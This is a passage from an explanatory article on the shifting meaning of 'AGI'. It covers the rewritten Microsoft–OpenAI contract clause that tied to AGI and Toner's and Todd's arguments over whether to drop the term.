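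- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, so Microsoft would already have lost less from a declaration of AGI than before. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

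Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal to remove this problem. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement of 27 April never mentions AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Brockman confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything, so he could welcome everyone to the AGI era without affecting the contract.

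Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, who can appeal and who may change it. An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong, but the answers for the contract are unflattering. Two companies wrote the condition in private, one would gain from a "yes" and the other from a "no", and for years the one that would gain from a "yes" was also the judge. The questions are also worth asking outside the contract. Huang sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Forrester's announcement of AGI ends by inviting clients to book a session on what to do about it.

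### Dropping the word

Toner thinks it is time to stop using the term AGI. AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so a system may meet one definition years before it meets another. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences among them would not have mattered. Toner imagines three people who discuss AGI and believe they mean the same thing, when one means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious.

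Her replacement depends on what the speaker wants to say. People who expect AI to change the world suddenly should name the milestone they think will cause this, such as AI research without human researchers, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can talk about AI "far more capable than what we have today", or about superintelligence.

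Some people think the same disagreement shows that AGI is near. They compare it to friends who live far away and plan a trip to New York. The friends agree at once on where they are going, and only as they get close do they find out that one meant Brooklyn, another meant a Broadway show and a third would have been happy anywhere in the state. The comparison explains well why the argument about whether AGI has arrived grew louder as models improved, and it agrees with Toner's picture of a cloud that we have now entered. It is weaker as evidence that AGI is near, because people can also disagree about a destination when they are far from it. Psychologists were already arguing about the meaning of "intelligence" in the 1920s, when no machine was anywhere near it.

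Todd makes the best case for keeping the term "AGI". He thinks most people use it to mean an AI that is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and that the concept is worth having because such an AI could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future. He worries that if AGI is announced too early, people will conclude that it was never a big deal and be unprepared for the real thing. Gordon, in the LessWrong post, hoped that an announcement would instead alert people to the danger.

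Todd also admits that, ideally, more precise terms would replace "AGI". He likes the milestones of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which include an "Automated Coder" that could replace all the software engineers on an AI project. He also considers "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. This term usefully covers a system that is amazing at scientific research and useless at most other jobs, which could change the world without being very general. But it hasn't caught on, and almost everyone still searches for "AI" and "AGI". He advises asking people which definition they are using, and being more specific whenever possible.

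New terms may not stay precise for long either. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still useful because it is as far from today's systems as AGI was from the systems of twenty years ago, so people can use it to indicate a rough direction without misleading anyone. One of her readers doubted this would last, having already seen people give the term bad definitions that suited them.
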